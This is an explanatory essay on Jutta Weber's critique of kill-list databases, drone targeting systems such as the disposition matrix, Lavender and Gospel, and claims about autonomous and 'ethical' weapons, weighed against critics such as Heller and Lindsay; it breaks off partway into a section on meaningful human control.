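# Jutta Weber on kill lists, drone targeting and autonomous weapons

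## Who is Jutta Weber, and how did research on robots and security lead to drones?

Jutta Weber is a philosopher, a scholar of science and technology, and professor of media sociology at Paderborn University in Germany. Much of her work since 2009 concerns military robots, drones and kill lists, which are lists of named or profiled people whom a state has marked for killing or capture. Armed forces and intelligence services now draw up these lists with software that searches very large datasets. Weber argues that these searches produce more and more suspects because of how the databases and search methods work, and that neither "ethical" software nor a human supervisor solves this problem.

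In the early 2000s Weber wrote about robots that engineers hoped people would grow fond of, and later about governments that prepare for disasters that will almost certainly never happen. She took the main ideas in her critique of drone targeting from those two subjects.

### A philosopher among engineers

thealit's *Jutta Weber*, a profile on the website of a culture laboratory in Bremen, lists a master's degree in philosophy and political science from Tübingen in 1994 and a doctorate from Bremen in 2001, on ideas of nature in the age of technoscience. Weber turned early to artificial intelligence, robotics and gender. German universities had no separate discipline for such work, so she moved between departments: philosophy of science in Vienna from 2004 to 2006, a computer science lectureship, a visiting professorship in gender research at Uppsala. In 2005 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman,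 who studies how people and machines work together, invited her to Lancaster. Weber has held the Paderborn chair since 2011, and ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, counts her among its members.

The discipline Germany lacked is science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make and use science and technology, and of the social choices that go into them. An engineer may ask how often a face-recognition program is right, while an STS scholar also asks whose faces it identifies correctly, who picked the photographs used to train it, and what happens to someone it misidentifies. Weber and other feminist STS scholars look in particular at how ideas about women and men are built into machines, and at whose work goes unnoticed when a machine appears to run by itself.

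Technoscience is the field's term for a condition in which science and technology can no longer be separated. Weber (2007), in *Eine kleine Einführung in die feministische Technowissenschaftsforschung*, a short introduction to feminist technoscience studies, describes state, industry, military and research as ever more closely entwined. She draws much of this picture from Donna Haraway, the American theorist who announced a new kind of technical reasoning in her 1985 "Cyborg Manifesto". On this account, the aim of older science was to represent the world and explain it by causes, whereas the main aim of technoscience is to make things work. Weber (2010), in *Making worlds*, concedes that it would be difficult to prove that a new epoch of knowledge has begun. Her critique of weapons depends only on the narrower claim that certain search methods work by trial and error, which anyone can check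 by examining the methods.

### Helpless machines

Around 2000 some roboticists set out to build machines with social skills. Weber (2005) writes in *Helpless machines and true loving care givers* that they promised robots for care, education and entertainment that would have emotions, hold a conversation, learn and develop a personality. Many designers took the bond between an infant and its caregiver as their model because they wanted the robot to learn from people as a baby does. The best-known example is Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. It had big eyes, movable ears and a babbling voice, and Breazeal designed it so that visitors would treat it much as parents treat a baby.

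Weber's title names both the machine that plays a helpless infant and the loving caregiver it needs somebody to play. Designers borrowed this model from family life, where the caregiver has usually been the mother, and this makes an old division of labour look like a fact about how learning happens. The model also requires a simplified notion of emotion. A program can only handle emotions that its makers have sorted into a few types, each with its own facial expression and trigger. This leaves out most of what makes anger or affection understandable between people who know each other.

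The robots' clumsiness interested Weber less than the irony that engineers were now using the same words as feminist critics of technology. Those critics had long emphasized emotion and social life, partly to oppose the idea of intelligence as pure calculation. In a later essay, included in Paderborn University's list of her publications, Weber treats "situatedness", "embodiment" and "feeling" as fuzzy concepts that engineers use as a resource for innovation. Critics who simply ask for more emotion in machines are asking for something roboticists already want.

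Weber applied to weapons a point from her work on robots, that machines depend on people even when they seem to act independently. Before a robot like Kismet can seem interested in a visitor, its makers decide which movements and tones of voice will count as signals. The visitor slows down, exaggerates and repeats, and then reads a motorised eyebrow as curiosity. Observers credit the result to the robot. In *Human-Machine Learning und Digital Commons*, Weber argues more generally that people regard algorithms as more neutral than human judgement, although programmers have put human judgements into the software. She prefers to speak of a human-machine assemblage, meaning people, software, data and equipment seen as one arrangement whose actions nobody can credit to any single part. But she wants assemblages that do not hide their many contributors and for which people can and must take responsibility.

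A roboticist could answer that all this is true of babies. Parents treat babbling as conversation well before it is, and children learn to speak partly because adults read too much into their noises. Infants learn despite depending on generous interpreters, so the same dependence cannot show that robots learn nothing. On this view, what matters is how the machine later performs without the caregiver. This seems right as a defence of the learning method. Machines also now hold conversations that no robot managed in 2005, so a critique that rested on their incompetence would have aged badly. But the reply doesn't address who did the work or who answers for the outcome. Within the field, Winkle, McMillan and colleagues take up such questions in *Feminist Human-Robot Interaction*, drawing on feminist thought to make research on robots and their users "better" and "more ethical". They use feminism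 as a guide to improving the field, which is a friendlier use than Weber's.

Weber came to military robots through research on the ethics of robotics. From 2005 to 2008 she worked for Ethicbots, an EU project on the ethics of human interaction with robots and related systems. In 2009 she published a chapter on care robots and another on robotic warfare and "the rhetorics of ethical machines". The second appeared in a volume co-edited by Guglielmo Tamburrini, who led Ethicbots.

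### Preparing for the unlikely

Weber's other body of work concerns what she calls technosecurity, a culture that treats security as a technical task of detecting and preventing future threats. In 2020 she and Katrin Kämpf edited a special issue of the journal *Science as Culture* on the subject. *Technosecurity Cultures* (Kämpf and Weber, 2020) opens with a campaign speech in which Donald Trump proposed a technical answer to a political worry, calling for "a new screening test for the threats we face today". In the same year Weber and Michael Nagenborg, another of the 2009 volume's editors, published a chapter called "TechnoSecuritySociety", whose subtitle links catastrophic futures to pre-emptive security and mass surveillance.

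*Expanding technosecurity culture* (2021) shows most clearly how Weber's research on robots and security led to drones. It starts with the Cold War, when strategists had to plan for a nuclear war that nobody had ever fought or could test. Herman Kahn of the RAND think tank therefore imagined scenarios, including some in which hundreds of millions died and the survivors carried on. Kahn knew who the enemy was, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, planners faced the more diffuse dangers of terrorism, failed states and organised crime. The official commission on the attacks called on the security services to make imagination routine.

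FESTOS, an EU-funded research project, wrote short stories about future threats, including one in which a swarm of artificial insects attacks an eleven-year-old girl on her father's organic farm. The project deliberately favoured "wild cards", events that it thought unlikely but expected to do great damage. Weber calls this way of thinking possibilistic, a term she takes from an earlier author named Clarke. It means acting on what might conceivably happen, however unlikely, rather than on estimated probability. Suppose planners give the insect attack a one in ten million chance of happening each year and expect it to kill a thousand people. The expected toll is one ten-thousandth of a death a year, and a planner who goes by that figure will spend almost nothing on preventing the attack. A possibilistic planner will try to prevent it anyway, because it is conceivable and would be dreadful.

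This thinking leads easily to pre-emption, which means acting against a threat before it has taken shape, and to mass collection of data. Police looking for a particular suspect can ignore most information about everybody else, but any of it might matter if they are looking for a danger that no one has yet imagined. Weber's main civilian example is the Domain Awareness System, which the New York police developed with Microsoft. It combines images and readings from 3,000 surveillance cameras, 1,600 radiation detectors and more than a hundred licence-plate scanners with police radio and emergency calls, and lets officers reconstruct the movements of a person or a car over the previous weeks. Weber sees it as applying the military ideal of a complete live picture of the battlefield to a city at peace. She gives no figures for attacks prevented or people wrongly stopped, so the example shows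 the scale of the ambition but not whether the system does more good than harm.

Security measures can also create new dangers. Weber notes that more funding for security research has led to more laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which increases the risk of an accident or theft.

Defenders of scenario planning can reasonably answer some of this criticism. Sober planners had neglected events like the attacks of 2001, and they can't multiply probability by harm when nobody knows the probability. But Weber's argument still holds on the question of when to stop. Planners who work with probabilities can eventually judge a risk small enough, while those who work with possibilities never can, because somebody will always think of another one and ask what each new measure has missed.

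### Systematised tinkering

Fear of the unknown motivates people to collect data, and they search it using what Weber calls systematised tinkering. This is automated trial and error that looks for usable results without testing a causal explanation. In *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* ("A carefully constructed machine of violence"), Weber (2024) traces the idea to a work she wrote in 2003, well before she turned to drones. She was referring to the robotics and artificial-life research of the time.

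Evolutionary algorithms are an example of what she means. To make a six-legged robot walk, an engineer can use a computer to generate a hundred random patterns of leg movement, try each one, keep the few that carry the robot farthest, alter those slightly at random and repeat the process. After enough rounds the robot may walk very well, and the engineer may have no idea why this gait works better than the others. In the 2007 introduction, Weber stresses that researchers can steer towards a goal by selection without knowing the exact mechanism, and study the result afterwards. Tinkering is as old as craft, but a computer makes it systematic because it can run through more combinations than any workshop.

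The procedure finds correlations in records about people, that is, things that have occurred together in the past and that the searcher expects to occur together again. Large collections of records contain many such correlations. As a warning, Weber quotes the nearly perfect correlation between the divorce rate in Maine and margarine consumption per head.

Tinkering can still be a good way to build a robot or to come up with ideas. In a footnote to the 2024 article, Weber grants that abduction, the forming of new hypotheses to explain what one has observed, can lead to real insight. She objects to its automated form and to what people do with the output. One might say the difference is that an engineer can see when a gait is bad, because the robot falls over, while a search for future terrorists has no comparable test. If the security services act against a suspect early, no one will learn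 whether that person would have done anything, so the searchers lose the check that justified trial and error in robotics.

### The step to drones

When a drone strike targets a specific person, officials first put that person on a kill list and try to find out where they are. A crew, often on another continent, then flies an uncrewed aircraft over the place, watches through its cameras and fires a missile once a commander gives permission.

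Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017), in *Tracking and Targeting*, date the CIA's programme of such killings to Yemen in November 2002 and its extension to Pakistan to June 2004. The agency began with named individuals. Later it also struck people because their behaviour (their "signatures" or "patterns of life") matched what analysts expected of militants. By August 2017 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, had counted at least 3,734 confirmed drone strikes and between 6,562 and 9,561 dead, of whom 753 to 1,427 were civilians. These totals do not separate strikes on named individuals from strikes based on behaviour, so they cannot show whether the second method is more dangerous, but they do cast doubt on claims of surgical accuracy. Krasmann and Weber (2015), in the editorial of a journal issue on drones, had already observed that the presumed precision of drones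 is used as an argument for bombing cities.

The same 2017 article discusses a case from July 2007, when the crew of an American Apache helicopter over Baghdad took the cameras of two Reuters journalists for weapons. Another man nearby did seem to be carrying a rifle. The crew asked for permission to engage, opened fire, and later fired again on a van with two children inside, after its passengers had stopped to help a wounded man. Suchman and colleagues use the case to show how soldiers, sights, rules and fear together turn a person into a target, which is the same lesson as that of the sociable robot. Nobody had used a database to pick these people out, so the case also shows that people can be killed by mistake without data mining, the automated search of large data collections for patterns that nobody specified in advance. Anyone who argues against data mining in particular therefore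 has to show what the software adds.

In 2016, Weber's conference paper *'Find, Fix, Finish'* set out to show how the logic of databases and data-mining algorithms fosters "the production of possible future targets". The article "Keep adding" made this case at length for the disposition matrix, the American database of people to kill or capture. "Human-machine autonomies", a chapter written with Suchman, applied to weapons the question Weber had first asked about robots with big eyes and movable ears.

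## How does a kill-list database produce more targets?

By Barack Obama's presidency, the CIA and the US military each kept a list of people to kill or capture. Officials quoted by the civil-liberties website Privacy SOS described the lists as "separate but overlapping". The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools American intelligence on terrorism, built the disposition matrix to combine them. The matrix matched each name with the drones or special forces that could reach the person, and electronic folders held what the agencies knew about the suspects. According to Weber, Donald Trump later scrapped the matrix and handed decisions back to the military, and Joe Biden revived it in a modified form.

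Weber (2016), in *Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases*, accepts that political decisions help lengthen kill lists, but she thinks data mining also tends to lengthen them, whoever is in office. Her 2024 article extends the argument to the war in Gaza.

### Merging the lists

An officer who puts a name on a list usually has a reason, such as an informant's tip or a phone found in a raid, and knows roughly how far to trust it. Much of this knowledge is lost when the name moves into a larger database. The computer scientist Britta Schinzel (2019), who reviewed a German version of Weber's argument in the collection *Machine Learning*, stresses that after several rounds of merging and filtering, nobody can tell how or why a particular connection got into the matrix. An analyst may then see two agencies agree about a suspect without knowing that both relied on the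 same informant.

"Keep adding" appeared in a journal issue about lists in fields from gambling regulation to banking. In the issue's *Introduction*, de Goede, Leander and Sullivan (2016) argue that a list can help create what it seems only to record. Their example is the United Nations sanctions lists, which make al-Qaeda look like one coherent worldwide organisation by listing scattered local groups together.

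The type of database also matters. In a traditional database, somebody defines the columns of each table in advance, and every record has to fit them. Newer NoSQL databases accept emails, video and phone records without a common format. They are fast and flexible but less consistent. Users can store data without first deciding whether it is relevant.

Weber also observes that correlation becomes more "productive" as the data grow, because there are more ways to combine them. For example, 1,000 records form 499,500 possible pairs, while 10,000 records form about 50 million. If a small, fixed share of pairs look suspicious by chance, ten times as many records will produce about a hundred times as many chance links. Systematised tinkering involves trying out combinations without looking for causes, so it has no way of its own to filter out the meaningless ones.

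### Searching without a definition

Anyone who wants to find terrorists in a database has to specify what a terrorist looks like in the data. Weber points out that there is no internationally binding definition of terrorism and that American agencies use different ones. A defender could reply that an agency only needs a working definition. John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, offered something like one in 2012, in remarks that Schinzel quotes. He said a significant threat might be an operational leader of al-Qaeda "or one of its associated forces", an operative training for or planning attacks, or someone with special skills that a plot requires.

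But no phone company or camera records any of these things. Analysts have to use stand-ins, such as whom a man calls, where he travels and what he posts online, and many harmless people have similar calls, trips and posts. Weber quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in 2006 that data mining works better the more clearly you can define what you are looking for, and that searches for terrorist plots will always be fuzzy.

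The security services also have a strong reason to search widely. After the attacks of September 2001, critics accused them of failing to "connect the dots". Officials may face that accusation again if they miss an attacker, but they will probably never hear about the mistake if they add a harmless person to a secret database. Weber argues that the fear of missing someone leads the services to set very broad criteria, which quickly increases the number of people wrongly identified.

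Suppose that a million people live in a region and 10,000 of them belong to an armed group. A search finds 90% of the members, or 9,000 people, but also wrongly marks 1% of everyone else, or 9,900 people. Over half the people on the list are therefore false positives, meaning people wrongly marked as members. If a commander worries about the 1,000 members still missing, analysts can loosen the criteria, though they can also tighten them.

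| Illustrative search | Members marked | Others marked | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 70% of members, 0.1% of others | 7,000 | 990 | 12% |
| Medium: 90% of members, 1% of others | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| Loose: 95% of members, 3% of others | 9,500 | 29,700 | 76% |

Going from the medium search to the loose one adds 500 members and 19,800 other people, or about 40 wrong names for each right one. This is the clearest example of Weber's mechanism. The strict search uses the same method but produces a short and fairly accurate list, though it misses 3,000 members. False positives are hard to avoid when the people sought are rare, but whoever sets the threshold has a lot of control over how many there are.

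Real figures of this kind are scarce, and one that Weber cites measures something else. The FBI's watchlist, the Terrorist Screening Database, was one of the sources for the disposition matrix. The watchlist covers about two million people and has roughly doubled in six years. Weber reports that tens of thousands of people have complained to the US government about being on it, and that 98% of them were false positives. That figure is a share of those who complained, not of everyone on the watchlist, and the government had flagged them because their names resembled names in the database. People with no link to terrorism are presumably also the most likely to complain. Confusing two people with similar names is an old clerical mistake that has little to do with data mining. The doubling is better evidence for Weber, since it suggests that officials add names more readily than they remove them,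 but it doesn't show whether software or caution made the list grow.

### Contacts of contacts

Link analysis rates how suspicious people are by how often and how closely they are connected to people already under suspicion. The more often a man phones a suspect, the more suspicious he is rated, even if the suspect is his cousin. According to Weber, searches for the disposition matrix often went out two or three steps, to the contacts of a suspect's contacts and sometimes to their contacts.

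A suspect's circle of contacts widens quickly with each step. If everybody has 50 contacts and no two people share any, one suspect leads to 50 people after one step, about 2,500 after two and about 125,000 after three. Real people share many contacts, so the true numbers are lower, and coming up in a search does not by itself put someone on a kill list. But if analysts treat each newly marked person as a new starting point, the list can keep growing without any new information about what anyone has done.

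The US military had a different use in mind when it adopted social network analysis, the wider field that includes link analysis. Supporters said the method had helped soldiers capture Saddam Hussein. The emptywheel blog post *The Blowback Inherent to Network Analysis Kill Lists* discusses Gregory McNeal's account of how the government uses it to find the people a terrorist network most depends on, who may not be its most senior or best-known members. This use should shorten a list by picking out a few people from many. Mayer and Weber (2021) write in *Targeting from a Distance* that the method is "at the core of a rhetoric of precision" that promises "high value" targets. It could in principle fulfill that promise, but only if the links are meaningful, and a phone record shows that two people spoke, not what they spoke about.

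That is why the use of metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and where) caused such alarm. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said, "We kill people based on metadata," a remark that Fitzgerald (2025) uses as an epigraph in *Death by Data*. Leaked documents described an NSA programme called SKYNET, and Weber cites an analysis by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup, who called the programme's algorithms scientifically unsound. Hayden's remark confirms that metadata plays a part in killing people, but not that a high score led to a strike without other evidence.

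### Lavender and Gospel

Weber had a feeling of déjà vu when she read the journalist Yuval Abraham's reports on Israel's bombing of Gaza. Abraham's anonymous sources described Lavender, an AI targeting system, meaning software that proposes people or objects to attack and leaves the formal decision to a human. Lavender held information on almost everyone in Gaza, about two million people, and marked 37,000 of them as militants, meaning suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including those of low rank. Several sources said it was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. Weber also reports that another system, Gospel, sometimes produced 50 targets a day, as many as human analysts had previously found in a year.

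The 10% error rate must refer to the people Lavender marked, so about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been on the list by mistake. If Lavender had wrongly marked 10% of all the people in Gaza who were not militants, the list would have had nearly 200,000 names, several times its actual length. The error rate is slightly lower than that of the strict search in the table, so Lavender's criteria do not look very loose. But an army can also keep the error rate down by counting anyone with a loose connection to Hamas as a member, because fewer of the people it marks will then count as mistakes.

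Weber's moral objection holds whichever definition is used. She distinguishes the deaths of people wrongly chosen as targets from those of bystanders near a legitimate target. An army that knows of a 10% error rate and goes ahead has accepted in advance that it will deliberately attack some people who should never have been targets.

The Israeli army said in 2024 that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. Weber finds this hard to believe because the army has announced a cooperation with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. That is weak evidence, since the partnership does not show what Lavender does. She also argues that vague categories would produce a huge number of suspects even if Lavender were a simple database with no data mining. This may well be true, but it would mean that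 the definition of the enemy accounts for more of the growth in targets than the search method does.

Weber is also guessing about how Lavender works. She qualifies key details of the analysis with the word "vermutlich" (presumably). In her 2024 article she does this for the use of social media, and in *Kriegsmatrix* ("War matrix"), which the German antimilitarist group IMI published in December 2025, she does it for link analysis.

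Two figures in the 2025 article need correcting or at least checking. It says Lavender marked 47,000 people, but the earlier article gives 37,000 and cites the same report by Abraham, so 47,000 looks like a slip. It also says, without a source, that 83% of the dead in the last Gaza war were women and children. That percentage probably refers to civilians, a larger group that includes men who were not fighters. Neither change would affect the argument about databases. A death toll could not test that argument anyway, because it does not separate people whom Lavender wrongly marked from people who died near them.

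### Is error built in?

Weber describes error in these systems as a built-in mechanism of what engineers call optimisation, and rejects the idea that it comes from an early stage of development. According to Schinzel, Weber thinks neither a sharper definition of terrorism nor better software would solve the problem, because the method leaves out causal explanation. Weber also draws on Marijn Hoijtink, who studies experimental ways of waging war. Hoijtink argues that armies can count every failed experiment as a gain in data, so failure becomes a reason to continue.

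This is partly right, because a search for rare people by indirect signs will always produce some false positives, however much computing power is used. But informants and human analysts make mistakes too, so unavoidable error is not by itself a reason to condemn the software. Nor can we infer from it how many errors to expect. A causal explanation would help an analyst discard bad leads, but an army could also discard many of them by requiring more evidence before it adds a name.

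Political decisions affect how many people die. *Targeting Legality* (Holder, Minor and Mair, 2018) cites estimates that Obama approved a drone strike every 5.4 days and Trump, early in his first term, one every 1.25 days. Changes in the software are unlikely to explain this roughly fourfold increase. The figures count strikes rather than names on a list, but they support the paper's position that technologies do not determine their own uses.

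A rare account from inside a targeting unit suggests that a list can grow with very little help from algorithms. Jon Lindsay, an academic and naval reservist, served from 2007 to 2008 at the headquarters of a special operations task force in Anbar province in western Iraq. In six months its Navy SEALs and their partners carried out over 200 raids and captured more than 300 people. *Target Practice* (Lindsay 2017) describes an office far less automated than the system in Weber's articles. The server held more than a million files, about half the new ones were duplicates, and search engines were nearly useless. Reports spelled the name Muhammad in several ways. One analyst entered sheep as persons to track the ones a shepherd was using to smuggle weapons.

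Lindsay calls the effort lost to such mismatches "data friction", a term he takes from the historian Paul Edwards. He found that this friction made the unit concentrate on raids, because staff with limited time repaired the parts of the system that led to a raid and neglected the rest. For example, they put what informants said about tribal politics in separate files or did not record it.

Meanwhile, there were always more targets. The SEALs pressed junior intelligence staff for names, and the staff mostly kept their doubts to themselves, though no one had ordered them to. They built network diagrams around men they already suspected. A line labelled "associated" could make a delivery boy look like a conspirator, and the finished diagram helped persuade headquarters that the target was important. Headquarters spread its top-ten list evenly across three subordinate units to avoid seeming to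 favour one. When a lawyer who looked for ways to approve raids replaced one who had looked for reasons to refuse them, the unit's threshold for approval changed, although its data and computers had not.

Lindsay's evidence supports Weber on guilt by association and on how the origins of information get lost as it passes between people. But it casts doubt on her explanation, because no data-mining system produced the unit's targets. People who wanted raids were enough to produce many doubtful ones. The software probably adds speed and scale. A commander who already wants more targets than analysts can properly check will get many more from a system like Gospel. This claim is smaller than Weber's but still alarming, and the evidence supports it better.

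Outdated information causes a different kind of mistake. Lindsay saw network diagrams hanging on the walls long after the analysts who drew them had left and the insurgency had changed. Soldiers who rely on such a diagram can go after the wrong person even if no search adds another name to the list.

Armies don't publish their thresholds and error rates, which makes it harder to divide the blame between method and commanders. Outsiders have to rely on leaked documents, official denials and anonymous soldiers. The soldiers can describe what they were told to do, but they may have seen only part of a system, and no one can check the 10% figure without knowing how the army arrived at it. Secrecy may also distort the comparison with Lindsay. He had to leave out classified methods, but the censors cut nothing from his account of everyday office habits, because classification rules largely don't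 cover them. The public therefore knows more about the habits than about the software, and could easily overrate the habits' importance.

Insiders may not know the error rate either. Lindsay's task force kept a spreadsheet of its missions that had no column for the name of the person each raid was meant to catch.

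## Can a weapon be autonomous, or ethical?

With Lavender and the disposition matrix, a person decides whether to attack, at least formally. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An American missile test in 2013 came close to this. According to a *New York Times* report that the geographer Derek Gregory quotes in *Crossing the line*, a bomber launched an anti-ship missile off southern California. Halfway to its destination, the missile cut contact with its operators, then selected one of three ships and struck it. The Pentagon considered the missile only semi-autonomous because it judged people sufficiently involved in the targeting. The manufacturer would not comment on how the missile selected its target.

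The missile selected the ship, but people had sent it to that stretch of sea and programmed what it should look for. Suchman and Weber (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, think it is a mistake to consider only the missile when arguing about such weapons. They begin from the law of war, under which killing can be legal only if those who do it can tell combatants from non-combatants. They note that this has become harder while military spending on automated weapons has grown. They also object to calling automation an "advancement", because the word suggests that automation is inevitable, when people fund and design these weapons and could decide otherwise.

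### Where the word comes from

In Enlightenment philosophy, autonomous people govern themselves by principles they have reasoned out. Engineers gave the idea a different sense in the 1940s with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. It seems to pursue a goal, although it does no reasoning and somebody else chose the target.

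Engineers in behaviour-based robotics, which began in the 1980s, went further by dropping the central plan. They gave robots simple routines triggered directly by sensors, such as backing away from walls. Complicated movement emerges as the robot interacts with its surroundings. Suchman and Weber credit both fields with challenging the old idea of a self-contained mind that thinks before it acts. But they argue that the engineers brought part of that idea back by presenting the finished machine as an intelligent individual acting by itself.

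They find the same idea in the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, a plan for 2013 to 2038, which predicts "autonomous systems able to make decisions and react without human interaction". An earlier edition distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones, which only carry out a preset program. Autonomous systems would pursue a goal in unpredictable situations, "governed by laws and strategies that direct their behavior". That phrase could also describe a law-abiding person, but a machine's laws have to come from a programmer or from training.

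Suchman and Weber conclude that autonomy belongs to arrangements of people and machines rather than to any single part. A fighter pilot, for example, depends on radar, orders and mechanics. Christian Enemark makes a similar point in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the British Parliament. He argues that adding AI to a system usually redistributes tasks between people and machines, and does not necessarily put the whole system under AI control.

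If no machine is autonomous by itself, it seems hard for opponents of autonomous weapons to say what a ban would forbid. Suchman and Weber answer that human and machine actions in modern war are inseparable, but that law and politics must still mark out what humans are responsible for. A ban could do this by forbidding arrangements of people and machines that include no point at which a person can judge the target and stop the attack. Lawmakers could write such a ban without settling what a mind is.

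### What a soldier has to work out

Suchman made the argument more concrete at a United Nations meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016, by comparing how soldiers and machines follow rules (*Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, 2016). A soldier who is told "do not attack civilians" has to decide what the rule requires in the situation at hand. This takes situational awareness, which is an understanding of what is going on in a place, including its politics and culture. For a machine to follow a rule, its designers have to specify in advance, without ambiguity, the conditions under which it should act.

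The law does not provide that specification. The Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense, and a protocol of 1977 essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Suppose a man with a rifle walks towards a checkpoint. He may be a fighter, a policeman, a farmer guarding sheep or a fighter who wants to surrender. A camera can detect the man and the rifle, but the rule applies differently in each case, and fighters will try to look like farmers.

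Suchman explains the limits of testing by drawing on the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the software planned for American missile defence in the 1980s. Parnas distinguished between whether a program meets its specification and whether the specification suits the situation in which the program is used. Simulations can check the first, but checking the second requires repeated trials under realistic conditions, which nobody can run for a complex weapon with deadly consequences. Suchman excludes defensive weapons that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming unmanned device, because they don't have to judge people.

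Weber's claim that AI had made no progress towards situational awareness is out of date. She argued that machine learning did not solve the problem because it still needed data in specified formats. Current models accept ordinary language, photographs and video, and can often describe what the people in a scene are doing. They can also learn from examples, without a written definition of a civilian. But somebody has to label the examples, and armies often don't know who the people they killed were, even afterwards. The difficulty Suchman found in defining a civilian therefore also affects the training data. It affects testing too, since nobody can count a system's mistakes without knowing the right answers. This argument is stronger than Weber's because it would hold even if machines became more capable. It also applies to soldiers, whose mistakes are just as hard to count.

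### A robot without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, starts from soldiers' mistakes and crimes. *Mors Ex Machina* describes his work in this area as a programme of the US Army Research Office. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin cites an army survey in which soldiers back from Iraq expressed tolerance for abuse and torture. He thinks a robot would be worth having if it broke the laws of war less often than people do, though he does not promise a perfect one.

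His main proposal is an "ethical governor", which *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics* (2009) describes as software and hardware that control when a robot fires and at what. If the robot's main program proposes firing a missile at a truck, the governor checks the proposal against rules taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders before the weapon can fire. If the truck is beside a hospital, the governor can block the shot or require a smaller weapon. The robot feels no fear or anger and has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It could also record crimes by soldiers on its own side. Arkin acknowledges serious objections, including that responsibility may become unclear and that governments may go to war more readily.

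Weber (2009), in *Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines*, classed such proposals as rhetoric. Her essay "Vorratsbomben im Himmel" (roughly, "Bombs stockpiled in the sky"), in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *High-Tech-Kriege*, makes one reason clear. Someone has to decide who counts as a civilian before anyone can spare civilians. Weber recalls the "free fire zones" of the Vietnam War. American forces treated everybody there as a legitimate target, including children and old villagers, so a governor programmed with that rule would have approved the attacks.

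Software that checks strikes against rules would also fail to catch bad information. The first drone strike of Obama's presidency, on 23 January 2009, hit the home of Malik Gulistan Khan, a tribal elder who belonged to a pro-government peace committee. One of his sons lost his father, three brothers and a cousin. If the software had listed the house as a Taliban hideout, it could have checked every rule correctly and still allowed the strike.

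Weber also observes that the means to tell people apart already exist, at least partly. A drone's camera can read a number plate from 7,000 metres, although the pictures are often mediocre, and crews can follow a target for hours or days. The military could review the footage after each strike to see whether the attack was lawful, but Weber found no public sign that it does. Arkin could reply that if people with good cameras still kill civilians, that is a reason for software that blocks the shot. But such software would help only if the people who ignored the pictures chose strict rules for it.

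### Precision and the number of strikes

Weber's best-known objection is to calling weapons "precise". Her 2010 chapter, *Armchair Warfare 'on Terrorism'*, contrasts the promise of "precision" weapons with reports from non-governmental organisations that more civilians were dying. In the German essay she goes further, saying that such weapons cause more civilian deaths than traditional bombing because officials who believe the weapons are precise feel justified in using explosives where civilians live.

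A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an older bomb kills five civilians per strike in a town, so the air force attacks towns only ten times a year and kills fifty civilians. A new missile kills one civilian per strike, so commanders approve a hundred strikes a year. Although the missile is five times as precise, civilian deaths double to a hundred.

Weber shows that this mechanism is plausible, but she does not establish the comparison with traditional bombing. A rising death toll could also come from a war that would have grown anyway. Testing her claim would require knowing which strikes commanders would have refused if they had only had the older bomb. Krasmann and Weber do quote an example of the reasoning she has in mind, from the CIA's director, Leon Panetta. Defending strikes in Pakistan in 2009, he called the drone "very precise" and "the only game in town".

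The language can also make killing sound harmless. Weber writes that drone crews ask for a "bug splat", a computer simulation of the missile's effect, before each launch. American officials use the same expression for the killing of a suspected militant, and it is also the name of a children's video game about squashing beetles. The simulation may well save lives if it leads someone to cancel a strike, but Weber argues that a technical safeguard can exist alongside contempt for the people it is supposed to protect.

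### Heller's defence of the machines

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller published the most direct challenge to this kind of criticism in 2023. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, quote his conclusion that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to obeying the laws of war. Heller lists biases that distort soldiers' judgement and are hard to train away. He also denies that a weapon "decides" anything, because humans determine what kinds of people and objects it will attack, even if they cannot know each target in advance. Militaries have long accepted similar uncertainty when they use certain torpedoes and mines, or fire into an area to find out whether an enemy is there.

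Heller also argues that critics who reject these weapons on principle would have to forbid them even if they led to fewer civilian deaths. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, both ICRAC members like Weber, reply that the laws of war presuppose human beings who are flawed but understand what killing means. This explains why the loss of human judgement matters, but someone who calls the weapons intrinsically evil must still accept the civilian deaths they would have prevented. Suchman's briefing avoids this problem by basing its argument on what machines can do, though that argument could fail if machines improve.

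Schwarz and Renic are more convincing about Heller's evidence. Heller wrote that some central tasks in telling targets apart "involve little more than object recognition". To show that machines can recognise real guns, he cited a product that does so with "nearly 95% certainty". That figure comes from a company's promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Even if the scanner were that accurate in war, it would not be enough to identify combatants, because carrying a gun does not make someone a combatant. And where few people carry guns, most of those it flags could still be unarmed, a problem it shares with kill-list searches for rare militants.

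Heller and Weber both reject the idea that a machine decides by itself, and according to Schwarz and Renic, Heller also doubts that a human supervisor solves the legal and moral problems. But they draw different conclusions. Heller holds that the weapon carries out the intentions of those who program it, while Weber thinks that too many people and devices shape the result for it to match what any one of them intended.

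### The vehicle at 83 percent

Many governments and campaigners put their hopes in meaningful human control, which means that people have enough information, time and authority to decide on each use of force and answer for it. Suchman cites a version by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre with three conditions: operators decide consciously and on good information, they know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and they have proper training and a weapon that its makers have tested. The word "meaningful" makes clear that not every kind of oversight is enough.

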